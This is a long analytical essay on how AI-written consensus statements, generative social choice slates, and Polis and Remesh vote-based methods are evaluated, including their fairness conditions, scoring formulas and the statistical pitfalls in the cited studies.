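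The article's headline claims about fairness go further than these results. In the abstract, Tessler and colleagues write that participants rated the machine's statements as "more informative, clear, and unbiased", and the one-page summary printed with the article reports that the external judges gave them higher ratings for "perceived fairness". Yet the raters' scores did not differ significantly on whether a statement was a fair summary, the most direct question about fairness. The fairness claim probably rests on the finding that the machine's statements seemed less like the writer's own opinion. The 2026 follow-up also describes them as "more impartial" than the human mediators' statements. But a statement can be free of its writer's opinions and still leave out what some members thought. The lack of a significant difference also does not prove that the two kinds of statement were equally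 fair, because 155 raters may be too few to detect a small difference.

The outside raters also saw only first drafts, because the comparison with human mediators had no critique stage. Critiques changed how much weight the statements gave to each side. Tessler and colleagues estimated this weight by using a program that turns texts into lists of numbers to place each opinion and statement between "agree" and "disagree". Minorities made up 29% of group members on average. First drafts gave their opinions a weight of 0.29, in proportion to their numbers, while revised statements gave them 0.36. Outside raters might have found that the revised statements included the minority better, or those on the majority side might have liked them less.

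The article does not report asking the outside raters whether they agreed with the statements, so it provides evidence of how outsiders judged the statements' quality but not of whether they endorsed them. The raters' task also differed from that of an ordinary fresh respondent, who would react to the statement alone. To judge whether a statement captured the majority's view, the raters presumably had to read the members' opinions and compare the statement with them.

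### Members left out of the input

An earlier version of the system offers better evidence on how outsiders might respond. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, also used Chinchilla to write statements for groups of four or five people in the UK. Their system had no critique stage. It generated 16 candidates and chose the one with the highest average predicted agreement,

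W = (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_n) / n,

where u_i is the score predicted for member i. The Habermas Machine later replaced this average with rankings. An average assumes that the strength of one person's preference can be weighed against another's, and Tessler and colleagues note in their follow-up that people might gain influence by exaggerating how much they like or dislike something.

Members of the earlier system's groups preferred its best statement to the best opinion written by another member 65% of the time. In about half of the discussions, members began on different sides of the question. In 40.8% of those, at least one of the system's statements got "somewhat agree" or higher from every member.

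Bakker and colleagues saw that such results could mean either that the model was combining the group members' opinions or that it was writing statements almost anyone would like. To find out which, they generated some statements from the opinions of only three or four of the five members, without telling the group. All five members then rated these statements for agreement and quality on seven-point scales.

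Members whose opinions the system had received agreed more with the statements than members whose opinions it had not. The average difference was 0.47 points, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.73. For quality, the difference was only 0.10, and the interval from −0.05 to 0.25 includes zero. Bakker and colleagues conclude that the model tailored its statements to the opinions it received.

A member left out in this way is close to a fresh respondent. Her opinion did not shape the text, and she had no discussion with the people whose opinions did. But she was recruited in the same way as the other members, spent the same time on the task and also wrote a paragraph. If chance decided who was left out, the 0.47 points measure the effect of fit without the differences in effort, information and recruitment that usually separate participants from the public.

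She did not come to the statement entirely fresh, however, because she had just written down her own opinion. This may have made her quicker to notice that the statement did not contain it. She also had reason to believe that the system had used her opinion, which could have made her more generous towards the statement or more disappointed with it.

The difference of 0.47 is about what would result if half of the members left out had each answered one step lower on the scale. The loss of endorsement would depend on which answers changed. The share endorsing the statement would fall sharply if many of these members moved from "somewhat agree" to neutral, but it would stay the same if they moved from "strongly agree" to "agree".

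Fit should matter less in larger groups. Suppose we can place every opinion on a single line, that the opinions have variance σ², and that the statement lies at the average of the n opinions behind it. The expected squared distance from the statement is

σ²(1 − 1/n) for someone whose opinion went into it, and
σ²(1 + 1/n) for someone else from the same population.

The outsider's figure is about 67% higher than the contributor's with four opinions, but only 2% higher with 100. These numbers are only illustrative, because real statements are not averages and choosing the best of 16 candidates tailors them further. But the calculation shows why a statement for five people can lose support among strangers even if they resemble the group, and why the loss should be small for a text that draws on hundreds of opinions.

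In the 2022 experiment, people rated a statement's quality about the same whether or not it used their opinion, but they agreed with it less when it did not. High quality ratings from outsiders, such as the 155 outside raters in the later study, are therefore weak evidence that those outsiders would endorse the statement. Bakker and colleagues warn that some people may use "quality" as another word for agreement, but if everyone had done so, both ratings should have fallen.

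### Exchanging statements between groups

In 2023, Tessler and colleagues came close to an even better test of fit when they ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people. A specialist organisation recruited the participants to match the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks and used the machine in small groups to discuss nine questions. Unlike participants in most real assemblies, they heard no experts. They endorsed the machine's statements about as strongly as earlier participants had.

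Every group discussed the same questions, and opinions often moved in the same direction across groups. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and the share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The researchers found some evidence of a common shift on five of the nine questions, and none on Brexit. These shifts suggest that a group might accept much of what another group had written.

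The researchers could have tested this by showing each group's statements to the others, but they report no such exchange. With a sample of fresh respondents as well, it would divide the gap between participants and outsiders into two parts:

A_P − A_F = (A_P − A_O) + (A_O − A_F).

Here A_O is the statement's endorsement rate among people who discussed the same question in other groups. The difference A_P − A_O measures how much endorsement the statement gains from being the group's own, and A_O − A_F measures how much it gains from readers having been through the process. In an invented example, 85% of a group's members endorse its statement, as do 75% of people in other groups and 70% of fresh respondents. Of the 15-point gap between members and fresh respondents, 10 points would come from the statement being the group's own and 5 from having taken part in the process.

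Such an exchange would fit easily into Tessler and colleagues' proposed plan for larger deliberations. They imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, merge these into statements for clusters of ten tables, and then look for agreement among the clusters. They argue that people could inspect the statements at each level, which would make errors easier to find than if a model merged 1,000 opinions at once. If, before merging any statements, the organisers also had each table rate a few from other tables, they would learn which statements appealed only to their own table.

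### Separate raters for AI summaries

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) later asked outsiders whether AI-written texts represented them, but it tested summaries rather than consensus statements. The researchers collected opinions from 3,000 Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, wrote 750 summaries from samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on a question, then rated one summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for making policy.

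These raters were in much the same position as the members left out of the 2022 experiment, except that none of them had been in a group with the people whose opinions the models used. Bakker and colleagues had criticised earlier research on opinion summaries for asking only third parties and never the people who wrote the opinions. The 2025 study has the same gap because it has no ratings from the original 3,000, so it cannot show how much support a summary loses when strangers rate it.

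Its questions also don't measure whether raters endorse what the summary says. A good summary reports disagreement, so a rater can find her opinion in it alongside several she rejects. For "policy approval", raters judge whether the summary is suitable for decision-making, and a rater who doesn't share the opinions in it may still think that a fair account of public opinion would help a minister.

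Each summary had only six raters. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by about one point, the average of six has a margin of error of about 0.8 points on a five-point scale, which is too wide to judge any single summary. The ratings are more useful for comparing the models, which had about 900 ratings each. The researchers also trained a program on the ratings to predict them, and used it to find that models tend to under-represent minority positions.

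Other recent work, such as *Agora* (2026), concentrates on the quality of statements. Participants practise finding consensus with AI personas, and the researchers examined the quality of the statements participants submitted and surveyed them about what they had learned. Quality scores can show whether a tool helps people write better statements. But in the 2022 experiment quality ratings held up while agreement fell, so there is little reason to expect these scores to predict how many strangers would agree.

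## Sets of statements: generative social choice

On some issues a single statement can say very little. People who see abortion as a private choice and people who see it as the taking of a life may agree on preventing unwanted pregnancies, but a statement limited to that avoids the main question. A slate can include both positions and show roughly how many people hold each one by the number of statements given to it. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes the Habermas Machine as a tool for producing statements that people with different views may jointly endorse, and generative social choice as a way to represent those people in proportion.

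Other researchers have kept to one text and tried to make it fairer. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes a system that builds a statement word by word and treats the choice of each word as a public decision. This may help a minority whose view is compatible with the majority's, but no wording can reconcile contradictory views, such as that abortion should be legal and that it should be illegal. A summary can report several positions in one text, but the models in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* represented minority opinions less well than other opinions.

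A slate also needs a different test, because its statements may contradict one another and new respondents cannot be expected to endorse them all. Researchers instead check whether each respondent can find one statement that fits their views, and whether each viewpoint gets its fair share of the slate.

### How Fish and colleagues build a slate

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, normally deals with a fixed list of options. Fish and colleagues allow any statement that somebody could write, which is far too many for people to rate. They therefore use a language model to predict how a given person would rate a given statement and to draft new statements.

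A later version of the 2023 paper "Generative Social Choice" reports surveys on abortion from August 2024. The 100 people in the generation sample answered four open questions, summarised their position in three sentences, and rated five example statements from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"), giving reasons for their ratings. The median participant spent 26 minutes writing, whereas Bakker and colleagues' 2022 experiments had a limit of five minutes.

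GPT-4o wrote good statements for like-minded people but was poor at finding those people. The researchers therefore had it score how far each participant agreed with 50 points taken from the survey answers, and used the scores to group people with similar views. For each group, the model drafted a statement intended to satisfy the least satisfied member. Some groups had only five or ten members, because the researchers expected narrower groups to produce more specific statements. In trial runs, the model sometimes wrote only that abortion was a sensitive and controversial topic, so the researchers added a filter for texts that took no position, though it caught nothing in the study itself.

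With 100 participants and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The process selects them one at a time:

1. The model drafts candidates for several groups among the remaining participants.
2. It predicts how each remaining participant would rate each candidate, with an average error of just under one level in the researchers' check.
3. The process keeps the candidate with the highest 20th-best predicted rating.
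4. It assigns that statement to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings and removes them from the pool.

The procedure repeats these steps until it has five statements. The 20th-best rating matters because a statement needs only 20 supporters, and everyone else may reject it. The procedure is greedy, meaning it takes the best option at each step without looking ahead, so the last statement has to suit whichever 20 people remain.

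### Balanced justified representation

Fish and colleagues define a fair slate by a condition they call balanced justified representation. Let n be the number of people, k the number of statements on the slate, and u_i(α) person i's rating of statement α. An assignment ω gives each person i one statement, ω(i), and gives each statement n/k people, rounded up or down if necessary. The slate satisfies the condition if, under some such assignment, there is no group S, statement α and rating level θ for which

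|S| ≥ n/k,
u_i(α) ≥ θ for everyone in S, and
u_i(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in S.

Here α can be any possible statement, whether or not it is on the slate. If a group is large enough to deserve a statement and its members would all rate α at θ or higher, at least one of them must be assigned a statement that they rate at θ or higher.

For example, suppose six people share a slate of three statements, so any two of them are enough to deserve one. Four want a motorway limit of 110 km/h and two want 130. Everyone rates statements for their own side 5 and statements for the other side 0. If the slate has one statement for 110 and two for 130, everyone likes at least one statement. But the groups must be equal, so only two of the four supporters of 110 can be assigned to the statement for it. The other two are assigned to a statement they rate 0, although both would give 5 to another statement for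 110, so the slate fails. A slate with two statements for 110 and one for 130 passes. If the groups did not have to be equal, the first slate would pass as well.

The condition is modest, since a group has no valid complaint if even one member is satisfied. A stricter rule would forbid any slate where n/k people all prefer the same other statement to the one assigned to them. Fish and colleagues show that in some cases no slate meets that rule.

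They also prove that their process always satisfies balanced justified representation if the model predicts and drafts perfectly. Suppose a group of at least n/k people would all rate some statement α at θ or higher. At the start of the first round that removes one of them, the whole group is still in the pool, so the process could choose α, which at least n/k people would rate at θ or higher. The statement it chooses is at least as good by this standard, so everyone removed in that round, including the member of the group, would rate it at θ or higher.

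Real models make mistakes, so the proof does not show that any actual slate is fair. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants also vote on one another's statements and that organisers reject the slate if any of those statements reveals a violation.

The proof also covers only the people whose ratings the process predicts, but organisers usually want to represent a larger population. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) addresses this gap for slates chosen from answers that simulations write on people's behalf. If people's preferences share enough structure, a slate that represents a random pool of simulations will very probably represent the wider population too. A survey of fresh respondents can help to test whether real opinions have that structure.

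### Why the condition counts only one statement per person

Other fairness conditions add up each person's ratings of all the statements on the slate. Fish and colleagues argue that this would favour vague, inoffensive statements, and illustrate the problem with two people who need a slate of two:

| | Statement specific to person 1 | Statement specific to person 2 | Shared statement | Another shared statement |
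|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1's rating | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Person 2's rating | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The two specific statements give each person a total of 3 and the two shared ones give 4, so a rule based on totals favours the shared statements. Balanced justified representation requires the specific ones, because each person then has one statement rated 3. Fish and colleagues treat a statement as a complete viewpoint, so two statements that each fit a person fairly well do not add up to one that fits very well. They accept that adding ratings could be reasonable if each statement covered only one aspect of the issue.

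The example shows that the rules can give different results, but not that the shared statements are vague, since two people might both give a 2 to a precise compromise. Balanced justified representation doesn't prevent vagueness either. If everybody gave the same platitude the top rating, five copies of it would satisfy the condition.

The survey's wording probably offers better protection. Fish and colleagues told respondents that an ideal summary should capture all their thoughts, include their reasoning and be "concrete and actionable". Respondents also had to explain what each statement needed to add or make more concrete.

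### The abortion study

The 100 people in the validation sample rated ten statements in random order. Five came from the full process, and GPT-4o had written the other five from a single prompt. The raters did not know which slate each statement came from.

| Slate from the full process | Slate from a single prompt |
|---|---|
| Legal, as a decision for a woman and her doctor | Legal, as a woman's right |
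| Legal and accessible to everyone, as healthcare | Legal and accessible at every stage of pregnancy |
| Legal, private and free from society's judgment | Legal up to the first or second trimester, then restricted |
| Illegal in most cases | Illegal except for rape, incest or a risk to the mother's life |
| Not as birth control, but legal if the mother's life is in danger and, early on, after rape or incest | Illegal in all cases |

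Three of the five statements from the full process expressed much the same position. This is roughly proportional, since about 60 people in the generation sample had liked one of two similar example statements best, but it makes the slate less varied. About eight people had preferred an example statement that allowed abortion only in the first trimester. This position got no statement because a group needed 20 people to deserve one. Someone who wanted to know which positions exist would learn more from the single-prompt slate.

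The last statement of the full process was drafted for a group among the last 20 people in the pool. It leaves open whether abortion should be legal outside the cases it lists, so a method that allows for disagreement can still produce a statement that does not settle a central question.

To score each slate, the researchers assigned 20 respondents to each of its statements and looked at how those respondents had rated their own statement:

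| | Full process | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of the assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| "Exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
| "Excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| Below "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest dissatisfied coalition | 5 | 9 |

A dissatisfied coalition is a group of people who all gave the same statement from the other slate a certain rating, and who all rated their own assigned statements lower than that. For the full process, the largest coalition was five people who felt "exceptionally" represented by the call for a ban in all cases. For the single prompt, it was nine people who felt "exceptionally" represented by a statement in favour of legal abortion. This is consistent with the single prompt's slate, whose two statements for broadly legal abortion had room for only 40 respondents.

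A violation of balanced justified representation would require a coalition of 20 members, so neither slate came close to violating it in this check. But the check used only the ten statements respondents had rated, while the condition covers every statement anyone could write.

### How matching raises the score

Respondents did not choose a statement. After they had rated everything, the researchers assigned them so as to make the mean rating of the assigned statements as high as possible. An invented example with four respondents and two statements shows the effect:

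| Respondent | Rating of A | Rating of B | Assigned statement | Rating that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 0 | A | 6 |
| Ben | 5 | 1 | A | 5 |
| Cleo | 4 | 3 | B | 3 |
| Dan | 1 | 6 | B | 6 |
| **Mean** | **4.0** | **2.5** | | **5.0** |

The average of all eight ratings is 3.25, but the average after matching is 5. Cleo prefers A but is matched to B only because each statement must have two people. Without that requirement, the average would be 5.25.

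In the abortion study, the average rating over all ten statements was 2.74, between "moderately" and "well". That is weak evidence against the slates, because respondents should give low ratings to positions they oppose. Matching each person to one statement is reasonable in principle, since a slate only has to offer each person one that fits, but it makes a high score much easier to reach than it looks.

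Suppose that respondents ignore the text and choose one of the seven levels at random for each of five statements. The probability that someone rates at least one statement "excellently" or "exceptionally" is

1 − (5/7)^5 ≈ 81%,

and the probability of at least one "exceptionally" is 1 − (6/7)^5, or about 54%. Equal groups would hardly lower these figures, because each statement would be the favourite of about the same number of people. Random answers would therefore produce scores close to the 84% and 54% that Fish and colleagues found.

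The respondents were clearly not answering at random. They gave similar ratings to the three similar statements, and the 20 people assigned to the statement opposing abortion in most cases were very critical of those three. If we count those three as one position, leaving three in total, random answers would reach "excellently" or better only 64% of the time. The pattern of ratings is good evidence that the slate captured real viewpoints, though the 84% would not be good evidence by itself.

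Matching each person to a statement resembles selection inflation, because the researchers use the same ratings to choose the statement and to score it. Fresh respondents don't solve this problem, since their own ratings still determine which statement they are matched to. The researchers could instead have matched people using other information, such as a position they wrote down before seeing the statements, and used the ratings only for scoring.

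The single-prompt slate is the more informative result because the same people rated it and the full process's slate on the same scale, and the researchers used the same matching for both. Both slates benefit from matching, but the single-prompt slate may benefit slightly more because its five distinct statements allow more chances of a lucky match than the other slate's three near-copies and two others. Even so, the full process did better on every measure in the table.

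Fish and colleagues do not report a statistical test of the difference. The six-point advantage has a margin of error between 5 and 12 points, as calculated earlier. The means differ by 0.16. If the difference between a respondent's two scores has a standard deviation of one level, the margin of error on the 0.16 is about ±0.20, so the true difference could be zero. The researchers have published the responses, so others could run a proper test. That test would still compare only two slates on one topic. Another run of either method would produce different statements, so comparing the methods themselves would require several slates from each.

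The 84% therefore supports only the claim that the researchers could divide 100 strangers into five equal groups in which most people had a statement close to their own view. This is some evidence that the slate represented views in proportion, because a slate with four statements against abortion would have left many people with one they rejected. But the 84 include people who want abortion to be legal and people who want it banned in most cases. They did not endorse the slate as a common position, and the result does not show what policy they would accept.

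### The follow-up with a word limit

In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on the slate's total length. Their system, PROSE, divides the words among as many statements as it needs. If the limit is B words, a statement of c words needs the support of about

c × n/B

people. With 80 people and 160 words, a ten-word statement needs five supporters. Small groups can therefore get a short statement, whereas a slate of five would require 16 people for each.

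The researchers also prove how much the fairness guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. If its predicted ratings are wrong by up to β levels, and the statements it drafts fall short of the best available by up to δ levels, representation can fall short by up to 2β + δ levels. They show that no other process could guarantee a smaller shortfall. If predictions are off by one level and drafting is perfect, the shortfall can be two levels, which is a lot on PROSE's six-level scale.

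PROSE also deals with vagueness more directly. Boehmer and colleagues noticed that language models gave high ratings to short, generic statements. They therefore had the model score each statement from 1 to 6 both for agreement and for specificity, meaning how much detail from the person's own text it contained. The predicted rating is

agreement − (6 − specificity)/5,

so a completely generic statement loses one point. This penalty changes which statements the system selects, but it cannot show whether real people would prefer the more specific ones.

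The study used existing texts instead of new respondents: three sets of 80 patient reviews, two about a birth control pill and one about an obesity drug, and suggestions from 41 people in a Polis consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. The researchers judged it infeasible to ask the writers for ratings, so they had GPT-4o predict them, using a different prompt from the one in PROSE. These simulated raters represented the same people whose texts had gone into the slates, so the study has no equivalent, real or simulated, of the validation sample.

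On this measure, PROSE had a higher mean score than each of the four alternatives on all four datasets, with means from 3.39 to 3.87 out of 6. Boehmer and colleagues found that 14 of these 16 differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. Both exceptions were in the obesity drug dataset. On that dataset, a slate that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any reviews scored 3.15, compared with 3.39 for PROSE and 2.75 for a slate that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt containing the reviews.

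A slate can thus get much of its score from a model's general idea of what people think, at least when a model scores it. The abortion study could have checked this with real people, since GPT-4o wrote the five example statements without seeing any survey answers. But only the generation sample rated those statements.

The fairness guarantee did not fully hold in practice. Boehmer and colleagues tested each slate against 100 other statements that PROSE had generated along the way. Between 5% and 19% of these statements revealed a violation in PROSE's slates, compared with 13% to 68% for the alternatives.

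The follow-up also gives a rough measure of the effect of matching. PROSE's scores use the assignments it made while building the slate, before the separate evaluation. For the two kinds of single-prompt slate, the researchers used the evaluation scores to choose the best assignment, as in the abortion study. They report that choosing PROSE's assignments the same way would typically raise its mean score by about 15%, for instance from 3.42 to about 3.9.

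The slates show a drawback of letting small groups get short statements included. One slate on the birth control pill has 14 statements, two of which differ only in whether the initial side effects "subside" or "settle down". Another statement is the single word "Disappointing."

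## Statements selected by votes: Polis and Remesh

Participants in Polis and Remesh write short comments and vote on one another's, and organisers treat the comments with the broadest support as points of agreement. These are people's actual votes, whereas generative social choice uses a model to predict how people would rate a statement.

Most voters don't help write the comments they vote on. Close to 2,000 people joined a Polis conversation about Uber in Taiwan, but only about 100 submitted comments. A voter who reads a stranger's comment for the first time, without having discussed it with anyone, is already much like a fresh respondent. If the top comment then does worse with the wider public, luck in the original vote or differences between the people who joined and those who stayed away are more plausible reasons than pride of authorship.

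### How Polis sorts people into groups

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes the Polis platform, where an organiser writes a short prompt and can add a few comments to start the conversation. Participants see one comment at a time, vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and can add comments of their own. They cannot reply to each other, which makes it harder for anyone to take the conversation off topic.

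The software stores the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each comment. Few people vote on everything, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that comment, and it removes anyone who voted on fewer than seven comments. Principal component analysis then turns the table into a flat map. This method finds the two directions along which participants' votes differ most, so people who vote alike end up close together. Someone with few votes has a row full of averages and would land near the centre whatever their opinions, so the software moves each person outwards by a factor of

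√(C / C_p),

where C is the number of comments and C_p the number on which that person voted. Finally, a clustering method divides the map into between two and five opinion groups, choosing the number that separates them most clearly.

The Uber conversation took place in 2015 as part of vTaiwan, a consultation process that civic technologists had set up. Its participants fell into two groups, one in favour of Uber and one against. The map's two axes accounted for 22% and 6.2% of the variation in votes, so the map leaves out more than 70% of the variation. The two groups capture the largest division among participants but few of the smaller ones.

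### Group-informed consensus

Polis ranks comments by a score that its makers call group-informed or group-aware consensus. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the nonprofit behind Polis, sets out the calculation. For each opinion group g, the software estimates the probability that a random member agrees with the comment:

P_g = (members of g who agree + 1) / (votes from g + 2).

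The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody has voted yet. The score is the product of these estimates over all K groups:

C = P_1 × P_2 × … × P_K.

Suppose a conversation has two groups, and 120 people from group A and 40 from group B vote on each of two comments:

| | Widely liked comment | Divisive comment |
|---|---|---|
| Group A agrees | 90 of 120 | 114 of 120 |
| Group B agrees | 30 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
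| Overall agreement | 75% | 75% |
| P_A | 91/122 = 0.746 | 115/122 = 0.943 |
| P_B | 31/42 = 0.738 | 7/42 = 0.167 |
| **Group-informed consensus** | **0.55** | **0.16** |

These comments tie on a simple count, but the first has a far higher product. As the Computational Democracy Project points out, even one small group united against a comment can keep its score low.

The score depends on the number of groups and is not a percentage of anything. A comment with 75% agreement in every group scores about 0.56 when there are two groups and 0.24 when there are five. A pass also counts as a vote, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

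Remesh uses lowest-group support instead, which would be 75% for the first comment and 15% for the second. The two scores rank these comments in the same order, but they can disagree. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Suppose 60 out of 100 people approve of a comment, and the groups have 70 and 30 members. Lowest-group support is highest when 60% of each group approve. The product is highest when all 30 members of the smaller group approve and only 30 of the other 70 do, which gives 1 × 3/7 = 0.43, compared with 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for the even split. Polis can therefore rank a comment that most of the larger group did not approve above one that a majority of each group approved.

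### Choosing and reporting with the same votes

A Polis report lists the comments with the highest scores, together with the votes that produced those scores. These scores are subject to selection inflation, which is worse because each comment receives few votes. Blair and colleagues found that in the median Polis conversation in PrefLib, a public library of voting data, participants cast only 15.5% of possible votes. One conversation, about a $15 minimum wage in Seattle, had 339 participants, 54 comments and 15.7% of possible votes, or about 53 votes per comment. If those votes came equally from two groups, and a comment's true support was 70% in both, its measured support would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points in each group. Luck almost certainly raises the scores of the top few among 54 such comments.

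The software limits this inflation in two ways. The added 1 and 2 pull scores based on few votes towards one half, so a comment that five out of five people like gets 6/7, or 0.86, instead of 1. Newer versions of Polis also choose which comment to show next, with a probability proportional to

[P_agree × (1 − P_pass) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]².

Here P_agree and P_pass are the estimated chances that a participant agrees or passes, E is larger for comments that help to place people on the map, and N is the number of votes so far. The last factor is 9 for a new comment and falls towards 1. A comment that gets lucky agreements early is then shown to more people, whose votes tend to correct its score. But a comment with an unlucky start may never get enough votes to recover.

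Chance also affects the groups, because the software forms them from the same votes. Blair and colleagues tested how much this matters with complete votes from surveys at two French presidential elections, in which people could approve of any number of candidates. They hid some of the votes, recalculated the Polis ranking and compared it with the ranking from all the votes. The two rankings differed noticeably when fewer than half of the votes were visible. When the researchers imitated the way Polis chooses what to show, the rankings were even negatively correlated at low shares of visible votes, so candidates near the top of one tended to be near the bottom of the other.

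Even with more votes, the Polis score would still depend on how voters are grouped. With every vote visible, it ranked Bayrou, a centrist whom 47% of voters approved of in 2007, eleventh out of twelve candidates. It ranked Laguiller first, although her support was more concentrated than his. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the score can change considerably with the choice of groups.

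Blair and colleagues propose scores that do not depend on one set of groups. To score a comment x, they take each comment y in turn and split the voters into those who approve of y and those who don't. One version of their score is

B(x) = average over all y of min(approval of x among approvers of y, approval of x among the rest).

This is lowest-group support averaged over many possible divisions. Another of their scores takes every pair of people who both approve of x and adds up how much they disagree about everything else. Both scores ranked Bayrou first and stayed fairly stable when votes were missing. However, the test compared each score's ranking only with the ranking the same score produced from complete votes, so it measures stability and not whether the ranking is right. The researchers also grouped the voters once, at the end, whereas Polis updates its groups as votes come in.

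In the Seattle conversation, each of the three scores ranked a different comment first. The top comment by the Polis score, with 59% approval, expressed concern that customers would have to pay more and would spend less. By the averaged version of lowest-group support, the top comment said that no business should pay less than a livable wage (63%), and by the score based on pairs, it called the measure a good if imperfect start on income inequality (72%). An organiser who reported only the top comment as common ground could have reported either concern about the policy or support for it, depending on the formula. Showing all three comments to new respondents would cost little and would give a better idea of what the city agreed on than testing only one.

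The inflation is smaller when organisers keep many comments. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a Polis conversation about how AI chatbots should behave. Participants submitted 275 statements, whose median score was 0.70, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 different ideas. The cut-off was 0.723, which with two groups would mean about 85% agreement in each. Because the cut-off was close to the median, statements needed little luck to be chosen, although chance could easily have decided which of the statements near the cut-off were kept.

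### Who turns up

Anyone with the link can usually join a Polis conversation. For the Uber conversation, the organisers invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and other interested groups, posted on social media, and paid for Facebook advertisements to reach people of both sexes from different parts of the country. After they removed unclear, irrelevant and repetitive comments, and participants who had cast fewer than seven votes, 98 comments and 1,238 participants remained.

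Small and colleagues write that the facilitators stopped recruiting once participation was sufficient to gauge public sentiment, comparable to or higher than in opinion polls. But a larger sample reduces only random error. More volunteers would not have changed the fact that drivers whose income depended on the decision had far more reason to take part than people who rarely take taxis.

Group-informed consensus corrects for part of this problem. Suppose a comment has 90% agreement among Uber's supporters and 60% among its opponents, and the public is evenly divided between them. If supporters make up 80% of participants, overall agreement will be 84% instead of 75%. Group-informed consensus multiplies the two shares, so it will be 0.54 whatever the size of each group. This works only if each group's participants resemble the members who do not take part. It also cannot include a group that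 hardly took part, such as older people who do not use the internet.

Participants also vote under conditions that outsiders do not share. Organisers can show them the map of opinion groups while the conversation is still open, and Small and colleagues noted that no study had measured how this affects votes. People who join early miss later comments unless they come back.

The points of agreement in the Uber conversation were fairly general. Both groups supported fair regulation, liability insurance for drivers and improvements to taxi services. Small and colleagues observe that several of these topics divided people when they were worded differently. For instance, opponents of Uber rejected the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but did not deny that taxi services could be better. Voting on many phrasings of an issue helps organisers find one that both sides accept, but much of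 the agreement may then come from the wording.

The votes that Small and colleagues report for these comments all come from participants. They are good evidence that people on both sides of the dispute could agree on something, but they don't show how many Taiwanese adults would have agreed. Measuring that would have required a separate vote by a representative sample, which a group using Remesh in the United States included in its process.

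### How a Remesh dialogue becomes a policy

In a collective dialogue on Remesh, a moderator sends participants information and open questions. Participants write answers, vote on whether they agree with other people's answers, and choose between two answers at a time. With hundreds of participants, each person can vote on only a small fraction of the answers, so Remesh uses machine-learning models to predict the remaining votes and includes these predictions in the agreement figures.

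Konya and colleagues used such dialogues in 2023 to develop three policies on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccine information. Each policy took about two weeks and cost between $9,500 and $12,000, most or all of it spent on recruiting participants.

The process began with a dialogue among 250 or 300 Americans, who learned about the issue and said how an assistant should behave. GPT-4 summarised the answers with the highest lowest-group support and turned them into clauses. For each clause, the system then looked for the answer that best justified it and calculated

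justification = entailment × lowest-group support,

where entailment is GPT-4's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how far the clause follows from the answer. One clause told assistants to provide links to reputable medical sources. It had an entailment of 0.8 and came from an answer with 60% lowest-group support, so it scored 0.48. This calculation gives organisers a way to notice clauses that the model invented, though the same model makes the estimate. Of the 30 to 40 clauses that GPT-4 typically wrote, the organisers chose between 7 and 15 by hand.

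Experts, including doctors, AI policy specialists and United Nations staff, then suggested changes. The organisers found these experts through their personal networks. In a second dialogue, again with 250 or 300 people, participants criticised the revised policy and gave reasons for and against supporting it. The organisers made further changes and put the final version to a vote among about 1,000 new recruits.

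After the first participants gave their answers, the text passed through a language model, experts and two rounds of decisions by the organisers. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that biased or ignorant facilitators could damage the result. The final vote is a check on these steps because people voted on the finished text, and the result does not rely on predicted votes. But the first participants never voted on that text, so the vote cannot show how much the policy differed from their original answers, and there is no figure for their support to compare with the final vote.

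### The final vote

| Policy for AI assistants | Overall support | Lowest-group support | Least supportive groups | Support for single clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% | Women, Black people, non-religious people, people with no more than a high-school education | 63–81% |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% | Members of non-Christian religions | 76–94% |
| Vaccine information | 78% | 72% | Republicans | 64–95% |

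Konya and colleagues chose vaccines to see whether the process could find agreement on a politically divisive subject. Large majorities of both parties supported the policy, 87% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans. The sample included roughly 350 Democrats and 280 Republicans, which gives a margin of error of about ±6 points for the difference between them, so the 15-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

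People can support a policy without supporting everything in it. Only 63% of respondents supported the least popular medical clause, so at most 63% can have supported all of them. Since 75% supported the policy as a whole, at least 12% must have supported it without supporting every clause. For vaccines, the same calculation gives at least 14%. The clauses on wars and conflicts averaged 85% support, four points more than the policy itself, so some people evidently supported most of the clauses but not the policy.

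The clause votes are also a small test of whether vagueness wins approval. The final medical policy contains both a vague clause on research from "trusted sources" and the more specific ranking of sources that the team added after doctors objected. The vaguer clause had no advantage, with 63% support compared with 64% for the ranking. The comparison is imperfect because the clause about trusted sources also told assistants not to give a diagnosis or treatment advice, which some people may have disliked.

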